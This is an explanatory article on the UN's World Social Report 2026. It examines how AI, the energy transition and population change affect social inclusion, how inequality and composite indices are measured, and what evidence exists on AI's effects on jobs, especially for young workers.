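# The UN's World Social Report 2026: how AI, the energy transition and population change can leave people behind

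## What the report is and what it argues

On 15 October 2026, the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) released the *World Social Report 2026*, subtitled "The New Economics of Social Inclusion: Making Transformations Work for All". The report warns that artificial intelligence, the shift to renewable energy and changes in the size and age of populations could deepen inequality. UN DESA uses both "transformation" and "transition" to mean a large economic, digital or energy change in a country. It argues that countries produce less when they leave people out of these changes, so including them is an investment as well as a duty.

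### Who wrote it, and for whom

UN DESA is part of the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff that works under the Secretary-General. It collects and analyses economic, social and environmental data, helps member states negotiate, and advises governments on turning the outcomes of UN conferences into national programmes. The World Social Report is its flagship publication on social development. *New UN Report Warns of Global Social Crisis* (2025), UN DESA's press release for the previous edition, calls the series a background document for discussion between governments. Delegates can quote the report in negotiations and ministries can borrow from it, but no government is obliged to use it.

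Rashmi Banga, who heads the Development Research Branch in UN DESA's Economic Analysis and Policy Division, led the core team for the 2026 edition. Li Junhua, the department's under-secretary-general, and two other senior officials gave overall guidance, and Secretary-General António Guterres signed the foreword. Banga presented the report in New York with Bjørg Sandkjær, UN DESA's assistant secretary-general for policy coordination, and Guterres sent a video message. An Inter Press Service story, republished as Global Issues' *Prioritize Social Inclusion as Rapid Transformations Risk Leaving Millions Behind* (2026), gives the release date as 5 October. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the media advisory from the United Nations (2026) embargoed the text until 12:30 pm New York time on 15 October.

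### Four terms

Social inclusion means people's ability to take part in work, services and decisions whatever their income, sex, age, disability or origin. People can be excluded without being poor, as when a well-paid wheelchair user cannot get into a polling station. The UN text summarised in UN DESA's *Promoting social integration through social inclusion* sets out what states should do: provide universal social protection and basic services such as health care and housing, open labour markets to more people, remove discriminatory laws, and enable participation by groups that usually have little say.

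Informal employment is work without legal recognition, a secure contract or social insurance. Many street vendors work this way, and so does a cook whom a registered restaurant pays in cash and never enrols in a pension scheme. Informal work is the norm in much of the world. In 2025 it employed 58 per cent of all workers, according to a UN DESA figure reported in Xinhua's *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026).

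NEET stands for "not in employment, education or training". Unemployment figures count only people who are looking for a job, so a nineteen-year-old who stays at home to look after her brothers and has stopped looking for paid work is NEET but not counted as unemployed. According to Xinhua's account of the report, 27 per cent of women aged 15 to 24 were NEET in 2025. Li, writing before a UN meeting in February 2026, put the share for young people of both sexes at just over 20 per cent and added that most NEET young people are women.

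Social protection covers the pensions, benefits, cash transfers and insurance that guard people against poverty and loss of income. Nearly four billion people have none of it, according to Li. Informal employment is part of the reason, because in many countries pensions and sickness pay depend on contributions that only registered employers make. As a result, the people most likely to need help when an industry shrinks often have no insurance.

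### The argument, step by step

UN DESA begins with what people need before they can gain from a transition, which is often a specialised skill and access to recent technology, according to a UN News story republished as Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026). Even where there is an internet connection, cost and poor service keep people from making full use of it, according to the Inter Press Service story on Global Issues. For example, when an office brings in AI software, an accountant with a degree, a fast connection at home and some savings can learn the new tools and may earn more, while a filing clerk without these advantages may lose their job.

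According to Global Issues, the groups UN DESA considers particularly vulnerable are women, the young and the old, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples, migrants and poor communities. Together they make up most of humanity, so a government cannot use the list to decide whom to help first. These groups also face different obstacles. An older worker may own a house but lack digital skills, while a young graduate may have those skills but find no employer willing to hire a beginner. A migrant may have skills and experience but no papers. No single policy will reach all three, and training alone would help only the older worker.

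According to UN DESA, as reported by Global Issues, people who start outside key systems face steeper barriers when they try to catch up later. A girl without internet access, for example, misses the practice she would need for a later digital skills course, and without the course she misses the job in which colleagues would have taught her the rest. UN DESA concludes that governments should act early. It puts the cost of postponing investment in social protection by ten years at an estimated 12 per cent of a country's economic output.

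Early gaps do not always last, though. New technology tends to become cheaper and simpler, and latecomers sometimes skip a stage, as millions of Africans did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline. The claim is therefore strongest for advantages that build on themselves, such as schooling and work experience, and weaker where the only obstacle is the price of a device.

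UN DESA then moves from the losses of individuals to the losses of whole economies. It argues that when excluded groups get a real chance, more people work, they bring more skill to the work, and more of them start firms or develop something new. It also argues that workers end up in jobs that suit them better and that productivity gains spread more widely. The better fit between workers and jobs is the least obvious of these effects. If a gifted engineer sells phone cards because local firms will not hire women, each year her country loses the difference between what she produces and what she could produce, and nobody records that loss. These mechanisms are plausible, and economists have long worked with most of them. Their size is less certain, and so is the direction of cause, because rich countries can also afford more inclusion than poor ones.

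The report finally argues that policy can change the result. "Transformations are inevitable. Inequality and exclusion are not," Guterres said in his launch message. The foreword says that economic progress does not turn into inclusion by itself, and that policies, institutions and good governance are essential if everyone is to benefit. UN DESA bases this on a comparison of 168 countries between 2000 and 2024, for which it built a new dashboard. The Arabic-language summary in Annabaa's *التنمية غير المتكافئة.. حين يتقدم الاقتصاد ويتخلف المجتمع* ("Uneven development: when the economy advances and society lags behind") reports that countries with similar incomes achieved different social results.

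That finding is important, but it supports only part of UN DESA's argument. If one of two equally rich countries includes far more of its people, income alone does not determine inclusion. But the two may also differ in their history, their wars, the age of their people or the share of workers in informal jobs, and a government can change some of these only slowly. The word "inevitable" is also questionable. Populations will age whatever ministers decide this year, but the speed of the energy transition depends a good deal on taxes, subsidies and permits, and governments have some influence over where and how employers use AI. Guterres's slogan presents only the sharing of benefits as a choice, which leaves out the option of steering the changes themselves.

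### The "New Economics of Social Inclusion"

This is UN DESA's name for treating inclusion as part of how an economy grows. Its advisory for the launch calls inclusion an investment and a prerequisite for successful economic, digital and green transformation. UN DESA opposes the older view that a government should let the economy grow, tax the proceeds, and then spend some of the money on the people whom growth has missed. That view treats inclusion as a cost, which a government short of money can justify postponing. In Annabaa's summary, education, health, work, social protection and access to technology and energy count as components of a productive economy, whereas the older view would class them as social spending.

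A government might, for example, borrow to build a broadband network. On the growth-first view, it should lay the cables now and provide training or cheap subscriptions for poor households later, once revenue has risen. UN DESA's view is that a network half the population cannot afford or use is a half-finished investment, so the training belongs in the original budget. Both approaches might spend the same amount over twenty years, but they differ in what the government does in the first five.

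UN DESA also wants governments to stop judging their success mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and to look as well at poverty, access to education and health care, job security, inequality and the environment. It argues that growth should not be called inclusive if it benefits only a small share of the population.

Defending inclusion by its economic returns is risky, because not everyone will produce one. An 85-year-old man with dementia needs a pension and a carer, and neither will make him a productive worker, though the carer may free his daughter to take a job. If the economic argument were the only one, a finance minister could justify cutting his support. Guterres avoids this problem in his launch message, as Xinhua reports it, by calling inclusion both a moral imperative and an economic necessity. The foreword adds peace as a further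 reason. The economic argument serves to persuade officials who are unmoved by the moral one, and it would be a mistake to rely on it for more than that.

UN DESA had already used the phrase a year earlier. Its *Charting New Directions* (2025), the programme for a policy dialogue on 24 October 2025, lists a panel with exactly this title and includes the economist Jayati Ghosh among the speakers. Li opened the event by calling for a rethink of growth models, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

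### From the 2025 edition to Doha

The previous edition, UN DESA's *World Social Report 2025: A New Policy Consensus to Accelerate Social Progress* (2025), dealt with insecurity, inequality and distrust, and how each feeds the others. United Nations University (2025), whose development economics institute in Helsinki co-produced that edition, announced it on 24 April 2025. By that report's count, over 2.8 billion people lived on between $2.15 and $6.85 a day, so a small setback could push them into poverty. About 60 per cent of people worried about losing their job and not finding another, and more than half had little or no trust in their government. UN DESA proposed a policy consensus based on equity, economic security for all, and solidarity.

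The 2026 edition, which came eighteen months after the 2025 one, starts from how economies are changing rather than how secure people feel, and it appeals to productivity rather than solidarity. UN DESA's economic analysts prepared it, whereas the department's Division for Inclusive Social Development prepared the 2025 edition with the Helsinki institute. That may account for some of the change in tone. Much of the substance carried over, though. The 2025 edition already had passages on the digital gap, ageing societies, support for workers in the move to a greener economy and the shortcomings of GDP.

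The 2025 and 2026 editions measure the spread of rising income inequality differently, the first by population and the second by number of countries. In 2025 UN DESA wrote that 65 per cent of the world's people live in countries where income inequality is growing. In 2026 it reported that inequality had risen in more than 50 countries between 2000 and 2024, which is well under half of the world's states. The two figures are compatible because a few very populous countries are enough to produce the larger percentage.

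Between the two editions, governments met in Doha, Qatar, for the Second World Summit for Social Development, from 4 to 6 November 2025, and adopted the Doha Political Declaration. The summit was modelled on the one held in Copenhagen in 1995, which had set the three aims of ending poverty, promoting employment and decent work, and fostering social integration. In his *Bilingual Opening Remarks to the Second World Summit for Social Development* (United Nations, 2025), Guterres said that over a billion people had escaped extreme poverty since Copenhagen and that global unemployment was near a historic low. This progress is hard to reconcile with talk of crisis, and it helps explain why UN DESA now emphasizes that people are missing out on gains more than it emphasizes a lack of gains.

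Li, whose department supported the summit, has described what states promised there. To reduce poverty, they promised to expand social protection, ensure access to education, health care and other essential services, and give targeted support to vulnerable groups. The declaration also calls for policies that create decent jobs, guarantee fair wages and protect workers' rights. To improve integration, it calls for greater equality and action against discrimination, with particular attention to migration, digital transformation and demographic change. It also calls on governments to stop handling social policy one ministry at a time and to put social aims at the centre of national development plans. The 2026 report argues for this last change too, and gives an economic reason for it.

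No court can enforce the Doha political declaration, because it is not a treaty. Any pressure to keep its promises comes from reviews. The Commission for Social Development, the UN's main intergovernmental body in this field, first took up the promises in February 2026. At the launch in October, Guterres asked leaders to honour them, along with the Sevilla Commitment on financing for development. The first formal review of the declaration is in 2031, with further reviews every five years.

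## How the report measures exclusion and progress

### Four gaps in 2025

UN DESA starts from four figures for 2025, reported in the Global Issues launch story. That year, 58 per cent of workers were in informal employment, 27 per cent of young women were not in employment, education or training, about 26 per cent of the world's people (2.2 billion) had no internet access, and roughly 730 million people had no electricity. According to Annabaa, the report's indicators come from databases kept by the UN, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), so they are standard international estimates, not new research. The internet and electricity gaps have shrunk a great deal since 2010, while the two labour market gaps have barely changed.

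Statisticians estimate informal employment mostly from household surveys, in which interviewers ask people about their contracts, their social insurance and whether the business they work for is registered. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), which republishes ILO figures, notes that the measure leaves out illegal work. Labour statisticians have also revised the definition, so newer and older figures are not fully comparable. A difference of two or three percentage points between neighbouring countries may therefore not be real, but the large differences are. In sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries, nearly nine workers in ten are informal, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*.

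The same source puts the world share at 57.9 per cent in 2025, barely changed since 2015. The ILO calculates that the share rose by 0.3 percentage points over that decade and expects 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026, according to mind's *Informal economy and slow wage growth hamper decent work, ILO says*. A rise of only 0.2 points in 2024 meant over 34 million more informal workers, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*.

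A flat world average can also hide progress inside countries, because the workforce is growing fastest where informality is highest. Suppose two countries have 100 million workers each, with 90 per cent informal in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The combined share is 55 per cent. If the first country's workforce grows to 150 million and the share of informal workers in each country stays the same, the combined share rises to 62 per cent. The flat trend since 2015 is therefore weak evidence that national policies have failed.

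The share of young people not in employment, education or training (NEET) rose 0.1 percentage points in 2025, to 20.0 per cent. The UN Statistics Division expects it to reach 20.2 per cent by 2027, reversing earlier progress. Young women are twice as likely as young men to be NEET. This is consistent with UN DESA's figure of 27 per cent for young women, which implies a rate of about 13 per cent for young men if the overall rate is 20 per cent. In Central and Southern Asia, young women are four times as likely as young men to be NEET.

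The NEET group includes people who need quite different help, such as new mothers, graduates who have given up applying for jobs and school-leavers waiting for a university place. It excludes a girl who sells fruit for a few hours every Saturday, because labour surveys normally count anyone who does one hour of paid work in the week as employed. She is counted in the informal employment figure instead. A government could therefore lower its NEET rate by pushing young people into informal work, which UN DESA lists as a problem two lines earlier.

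Internet use has improved fastest. In 2015, more than half of the world's people were offline. The usual international measure counts anyone who has gone online in the past three months, from any place and on any device, so it measures use, not access. Someone who has a strong mobile signal but chooses not to go online counts as offline, and someone who goes online once a month on a borrowed phone counts as online. Whether people are offline because of price, skills or choice matters more for policy than how many are offline.

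The number of people without electricity has fallen from more than a billion in 2010. This is also a yes-or-no count, so a home with a small solar panel that runs two lamps and a phone charger can count as having electricity, even though the panel couldn't power a refrigerator or a welding shop.

The four figures can't be added together because they overlap. A young woman in rural Chad, for example, may be counted in three of them. Measures of multidimensional poverty capture overlap by recording several deprivations in the same household, such as poor schooling, bad housing and lack of clean water. According to the launch coverage on Global Issues, 1.1 billion people are poor in this sense, and about 887 million of them are also exposed to at least one major climate hazard. That overlap is a better guide to who is likely to be left behind than any of the four totals.

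Other indicators have improved. Guterres writes in the foreword to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* that social protection now reaches far more people and that maternal and child mortality continue to fall. The UN Statistics Division reports that the share of adults with an account at a bank or mobile money provider rose from 74 per cent in 2021 to 79 per cent in 2025, largely because people can now open and use accounts by phone or card. Progress has been quick where a company or ministry could extend a network. There has been much less progress in giving workers such as street vendors a contract and a pension, which requires an employer who can afford both.

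### Has income inequality risen?

UN DESA found that income inequality rose in more than 50 countries between 2000 and 2024, 23 of them high-income, according to Xinhua. The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The calculation pairs each person with everyone in the population, including themselves, averages the income differences across all the pairs, and divides that average by twice the mean income.

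If four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average difference is 12.5 and the mean income is 25. The Gini is the average difference divided by twice the mean, or 0.25. If the top earner's pay then rises to 60 and the others' pay stays the same, the Gini rises to 0.33, although nobody has become poorer. In a financial crash, the Gini can fall while everyone becomes poorer, because the rich lose most. The Gini alone therefore can't show whether people at the bottom are worse off, but a rise is a reason to check.

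Neither Xinhua nor Global Issues gives the number of countries compared or the size of change that counted as a rise. If UN DESA compared all 168 countries on its dashboard, the 50-odd with a rise would be under a third. The count in the 2025 edition was clearer, with the Gini rising in 52 of 128 countries over 30 years, according to a summary by Vision IAS (2025), an Indian company that coaches candidates for the civil service. In the other 76, about 60 per cent, it fell or stayed level. Much of Latin America saw falls in the 2000s, as wages at the bottom rose and governments expanded cash transfers. Brazil still remained far more unequal than Sweden, where the Gini had been rising, so a count of rises and falls does not show which countries are most unequal.

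The findings also depend on the years chosen. Vision IAS names China among the populous countries where inequality has grown. But China's official Gini peaked around 2008 and then fell somewhat, so a study that began in 2008 would count China, with its 1.4 billion people, among the countries where inequality has fallen. The choice of data matters too. UN DESA lists two inequality databases among the report's abbreviations, the World Inequality Database and the World Income Inequality Database, and they can give different results. The first combines surveys with tax records and national accounts to capture top incomes, while the second gathers results mainly from household surveys, which tend to miss the very rich.

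All of this concerns inequality within countries. Inequality between countries can move the other way. Suppose two people in a poor country earn 2 and 4, and two people in a rich country earn 20 and 30. The poor country's incomes then rise to 6 and 18, while the rich country's stay the same. Inequality within the poor country has grown, because the better-off person now earns three times as much as the other instead of twice as much. Yet the Gini for all four people has fallen from 0.45 to 0.25, because the poor country has narrowed the gap with the rich one. Something similar happened worldwide after 2000, mainly because incomes in China, and later India, grew faster than incomes in rich countries.

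The remaining gap is very large. The *World Inequality Report 2026*, from the World Inequality Lab, finds that the richest tenth of the world's people receive more income than the other nine tenths together, while the poorest half receive less than a tenth of the total. The average person in North America and Oceania earns about thirteen times as much as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. A country such as Malawi could not close that regional gap by redistributing income within its borders. UN DESA's country count does not measure the gap between countries, but the foreword addresses it by appealing for development finance and technology transfer.

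### The SIT dashboard

UN DESA uses its Socially Inclusive Transformation (SIT) dashboard to compare 168 countries. The dashboard sets each country's economic, digital and energy transformation against its economic and social inclusion to show whether inclusion keeps up with economic change. Measuring the two separately is sensible, because in a single combined score, a larger fibre-optic network could offset poor results on inclusion.

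At the launch, Banga named Malta, Ireland, the United States, Singapore and China as the five countries that do best on transformation. None of them is in the top five for inclusion, which is mostly European, according to Global Issues. Many African countries continue to fall behind, especially as digital technology spreads and energy systems change.

The data end in 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so the dashboard can show only AI's early effects on work and income. Its evidence on digital change comes mostly from the era of broadband and smartphones.

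### How a composite score works

Each ranking must come from a score that combines several indicators. Launch coverage gives the dashboard's broad headings but not its indicators, weights or formula. Every score of this kind requires decisions about all three.

Statisticians first put the indicators on a common scale, because a percentage of internet users can't be averaged with dollars of output. A common method gives 0 to the worst performer and 100 to the best. If internet use ranges from 20 to 100 per cent, a country at 70 per cent scores 62.5. If the worst performer then improves to 40 per cent, that country's score drops to 50, even though its internet use hasn't changed. Careful designers therefore fix the end points in advance.

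The designers of an index must also decide how much weight to give each component. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, distinguishes methods that derive weights from statistical patterns in the data from methods that set them on ethical or conceptual grounds. Statistical weights still involve unstated value judgements, even though they look neutral. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are easy to explain but, in the group's words, "essentially arbitrary". Designers can also ask experts or the public, but the answers depend on who takes part and how the question is worded. Another option is to try to infer what people care about from the choices they make and how satisfied they say they are with life.

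The same data can give quite different results depending on how countries are weighted. The UN scores countries' respect for trade union rights from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The UN Statistics Division reports that the world score worsened by 6.4 per cent between 2015 and 2024 when countries are weighted by the size of their labour force, which is closer to the experience of the average worker. The score worsened by 12.9 per cent when all countries are weighted equally, which is closer to the behaviour of the average government.

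The last decision is how to average. Take two invented countries, A and B, and suppose someone did want to merge transformation and inclusion into one number:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation score | 80 | 65 |
| Inclusion score | 60 | 75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| 60% weight on transformation | 72 | 69 |
| 60% weight on inclusion | 68 | 71 |

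The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two, so a point gained on one score fully offsets a point lost on the other, and the countries tie. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root, which favors balanced scores and puts B slightly ahead. A modest shift in the weights has a far bigger effect, putting either country ahead by three points. Readers of such a league table need to know how many places a country would move under other reasonable weights.

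### What the rankings can prove

The lack of overlap between the top five countries for transformation and the top five for inclusion is weak evidence about how the two are related. If transformation and inclusion were unrelated, the chance that two top fives out of 168 would share no country is about 86 per cent. The two could also be closely linked, since Malta could be sixth for inclusion and Ireland seventh. The correlation across all 168 countries would be far more informative.

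The rankings support the modest claim that leading on transformation does not guarantee leading on inclusion, but they don't explain why. Rapid change itself may push people out, or each leading country may have rules that limit inclusion regardless of its technology. The United States has no universal health insurance, China's household registration system limits the public services that rural migrants can use in cities, and Singapore relies on foreign workers with temporary permits. These arrangements are all older than the digital economy. If they explain the result, UN DESA is right to stress policy, but the transformation did not cause the exclusion. To test the two explanations, researchers would have to follow countries over time and see whether inclusion fell after transformation sped up, compared with similar countries where the pace of transformation did not increase.

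Ireland's case raises a different doubt, about whether all of the transformation is real. Its statistics office reported that GDP grew by about 26 per cent in 2015. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intangible assets to their Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets then counted as Irish output, even though Irish workers had not become a quarter more productive. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes the general problem that production inputs count in one country while companies book the revenue in another. Ireland's statisticians now publish an alternative measure, modified gross national income, which excludes much of this activity and is more than a third lower than GDP.

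This lifts Ireland's place on the SIT dashboard if the economic part uses GDP per person or output per worker. For example, if Ireland's economic score were 95 when it should be 75, and economic, digital and energy change counted equally, its transformation score would be almost seven points too high. Near the top of a ranking, that could raise it several places.

GDP can also affect an index indirectly, through indicators that divide by it. Analysts often measure energy efficiency as energy used per unit of GDP, so inflated GDP makes a country look more efficient than it is. They often measure social protection as spending relative to GDP, so the same inflation makes a country look less generous than it is. An index with both indicators would overstate Ireland's transformation and understate its inclusion, which would produce part of the gap that UN DESA reports. Malta and Singapore also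 host many foreign companies for their size, so it would be worth checking their results for the same problem. The check matters much less for the United States and China, whose economies are too large for a few relocated patents to distort.

### Two other yardsticks

Two older indices offer a rough cross-check. One, the Social Progress Index from the US non-profit Social Progress Imperative, scores countries on basic needs such as nutrition and shelter, the foundations of well-being, and opportunity. It leaves out income and GDP, so a country's social progress can be compared with its income. Nordic countries usually lead, and the United States ranks behind several countries with lower incomes.

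The SDG Index tracks progress on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, and gives each goal equal weight. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that works under UN auspices, publishes the index in its *Sustainable Development Report 2026*. Even the top-ranked countries face significant challenges on responsible consumption, climate and nature, partly because their consumption does damage abroad. Chad, the Central African Republic and South Sudan rank lowest, and countries near the bottom tend to suffer from conflict, political instability and a shortage of public money.

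Countries near the top of UN DESA's transformation ranking stand out less in the SDG Index. Malta climbed 12 places in a year to 24th in the index's 2025 edition, according to MaltaToday's *Malta climbs 12 places in UN Sustainable Development rankings*. The jump was that large partly because rich countries' scores are close together. *China ‘on track to surpass United States’* (Peng, 2026) reports that China has closed much of its gap with the United States since 2015.

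On the whole, the comparison supports UN DESA. The United States has one of the world's most advanced economies, but it does worse on both of these broader measures than its wealth would suggest. The measures are less independent than they look, though, because all such indices draw heavily on the same UN and World Bank data. Poor countries also do badly on nearly every ranking, which makes it harder to play down the importance of income.

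### Beyond GDP

UN DESA's call to stop judging progress mainly by GDP comes during negotiations on the subject. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. According to the United Nations, Guterres appointed a 14-member group in May 2025, co-chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A year later the group proposed 31 indicators covering peace, human rights and the planet; people's current well-being; equity and inclusion; and the stocks of skills, trust, equipment and nature on which future well-being depends. Nearly half come from the indicators countries already compile for the Sustainable Development Goals.

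UN DESA introduces its report with four gaps, but only the NEET rate (the share of young people not in employment, education or training) is also on the list from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, where it covers both sexes. The list leaves out informal employment and internet access, and it covers electricity at most indirectly, through the multidimensional poverty index. The group chose outcomes, such as healthy life expectancy, and deliberately left out what it calls enablers, such as technological capacity. By that logic, much of the transformation side of the SIT dashboard measures means rather than outcomes, and a country does not make progress simply by digitizing faster. The group's approach is better for judging a government's results, but UN DESA's is better for spotting trouble early, because people without internet access or formal work today may be poorer in ten years.

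A list of 31 indicators doesn't show whether a country is better off overall when, for example, loneliness rises but air quality improves. The group therefore recommended developing a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on which. One option would start from household disposable income per person, then raise it for countries less unequal than a fixed benchmark and lower it for more unequal ones. A broader version would also lower the figure for poor health or a degraded environment, which requires deciding how much income a year of healthy life is worth.

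Governments are no closer to agreement. On 4 September 2026, the negotiators circulated a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. Some contributors wanted no headline number, others a few, and others a single composite index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Meanwhile, Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and the UK tracks 59 of its own. Developing countries have pointed to gaps in their data, weak statistical offices and a lack of money to improve them.

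There is still a good case for keeping GDP central. It is one number, calculated by rules that almost every country accepts, and a finance minister needs it to forecast tax revenue and judge how much debt the country can carry. Growth has paid for clinics, schools and roads, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges. A single number also makes evasion harder, because a government with 31 indicators can nearly always find a few that have improved and publicise those. GDP can also be calculated without deciding how much equality is worth, a judgement built into every rival headline number.

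These are reasons to keep using GDP for what it does well, but it does not measure how people are doing. The group notes that in Northern America, healthy life expectancy stopped improving in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the pandemic, while GDP per person kept growing.

The practical obstacle is that several of the 31 indicators arrive two to four years late, while most governments publish GDP every quarter. If automation put many young clerks out of work in the spring, governments would know by the summer whether output had slowed or boomed, but would learn the effect on poverty perhaps three years later. Paying for faster household surveys would do more to change what ministers look at than agreeing on a composite index, and it does not have to wait for the resolution.

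## How AI changes who gains and loses at work

Economists largely agree on how AI could keep young people out of office jobs, but they disagree about whether it is already doing so. The usual explanation starts with tasks, because a job contains many of them and software rarely takes over all of them at once.

### From tasks to pay

At a translation agency, for example, AI can write the first draft of a translated contract, which used to be a translator's job. It can help with other tasks, such as finding the accepted term for a legal concept. It also creates new work, such as checking fluent drafts for hidden mistakes and deciding which clients' documents staff may send to an outside AI company.

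Danish workers already report new tasks of this kind. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and teachers. About 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted the tools, compared with about 8 per cent where employers did not. The new tasks included drafting content, reviewing what the AI had written and drawing up rules for its use. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other parts of the same job.

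Higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If AI halves the time it takes to translate a page, an agency with 100 translators needs only 50 to fill the same orders. If lower prices double the orders, all 100 keep their jobs, and if orders triple, the agency needs 150. Demand for payroll work soon stops growing, because a company needs only one payslip per employee, however cheap payslips become.

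*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) draws on an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that AI's effect on wages depends on which tasks it takes over. If AI takes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so an occupation may employ fewer people at higher pay. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall. For example, a translator who no longer has to type out addresses and dates becomes more of a specialist, while one whose knowledge of patent law is now built into software has to compete with people who never studied it.

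The last step is the split of income between workers and owners. Labour's share is the part of total income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Suppose an economy produces 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent, so workers get 60 and owners get 40. AI then raises output by 10 per cent:

| Labour's share afterwards | Total pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|
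| 60% | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| 57% | 62.7 | 47.3 |
| 54% | 59.4 | 50.6 |

If labour's share falls to 54 per cent, total pay drops by 1 per cent while owners' income rises by more than a quarter. Workers as a group still gain from the extra output if their share shrinks but stays above 54.5 per cent (60 divided by 110). A 1 per cent fall in total pay could mean slightly lower pay for everyone, or unchanged pay for most people and no job for one in a hundred. Workers with pension funds recover a little as part-owners, but few street vendors have a pension fund.

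Economists can describe well how AI could reduce labour's share of income, but they have little direct evidence on whether it does. Humlum and Vestergaard found that total pay at workplaces that encourage chatbots moved in line with total pay elsewhere. However, their data on company revenue stop in 2022, so they could not check whether owners had gained. The American payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use contain salaries but no profits.

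### Which jobs are exposed

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the index that the ILO uses to measure it. The researchers built the index from nearly 30,000 task descriptions in Polish labour data. Workers judged how far AI could automate some of these tasks, experts reviewed their answers, and an AI model helped score the rest. The researchers then sorted exposed occupations into four levels of exposure.

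The level depends on the average score and how much the scores vary within a job. On a scale from 0 to 1, a data-entry clerk's tasks might all score about 0.7, while a nurse might score 0.8 for writing up notes and 0.1 for dressing wounds. AI could cover most of the clerk's day, while the nurse would lose some paperwork and keep the rest of her job.

About 25 per cent of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent are in jobs with the highest level of exposure, according to *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary for an EU website (Párraga Pérez, 2025). Women are more likely than men to be in the most exposed jobs, largely because they hold so many clerical jobs. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of employed women are in the most exposed jobs. In high-income countries the share is 9.6 per cent, nearly three times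 the share for men (UN News, 2025).

Women were more exposed to AI than men in 88 per cent of the countries in the ILO's latest comparison by sex and country income, eTrade for all reports. The comparison dates from March 2026 and covers 84 countries, according to *ILO Report* by OHS Reps, an Australian site for workplace safety representatives. In Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines, more than 40 per cent of women's employment was exposed. Men more often work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, where AI can do less.

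The ILO now puts exposure to AI at 41 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. A year earlier the figures were 34 and 11 per cent, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. The mix of jobs in a rich country changes slowly, and the set of countries or the counting method may have changed, so the seven-point difference is not good evidence of a rise in one year.

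Low exposure in poor countries is only partly good news. A farm worker in Malawi is unlikely to lose her job to a chatbot, but she also has less to gain from one, even if she can get online. The scores for poor countries are also rougher, because they rest on the assumption that people with the same job title do much the same tasks everywhere. A secretary in Warsaw may spend the day on email and spreadsheets, while one in a small Ugandan town may spend it receiving visitors and carrying paper files.

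Exposure is a poor guide to job loss. Few jobs consist entirely of tasks that AI can do, and Gmyrek and colleagues concluded that AI would most likely transform jobs rather than eliminate them. An employer also has to want the technology, pay for it and fit it into the business. Even then, customers may buy so much more that the firm needs as many people as before. A task also counts as exposed whether AI would take it away from a worker or help her do it better.

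Employment figures so far are consistent with this caution. Nearly 80 million people in South-East Asia, 22.9 per cent of the workforce, have jobs exposed to AI, but the ILO saw few signs of large-scale job cuts there in July 2026, according to RYT9's *ILO ชี้ AI กระทบแรงงานเกือบ 80 ล้านคนในเอเชียตอ.เฉียงใต้* ("ILO says AI affects nearly 80 million workers in South-East Asia"). In the American payroll data, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026.

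The scores could also understate AI's future effects. Researchers rated the tasks against the models of their day, and newer systems that work on their own for hours may be able to do tasks that looked safe in 2023. AI can also harm workers who keep their jobs. DevelopmentAid's *ILO warns generative AI threatens women's jobs* reports that the ILO expects the biggest effects to be on the quality of jobs, including heavier workloads and more surveillance. If a call centre starts using software to time its workers' every pause, for example, employment statistics won't record the change.

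### The dispute over young workers

In August 2026 the ILO warned that AI makes it harder for young people to find a first job, according to Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026). The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The records run from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compare employment in each age group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

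Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. On data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent.

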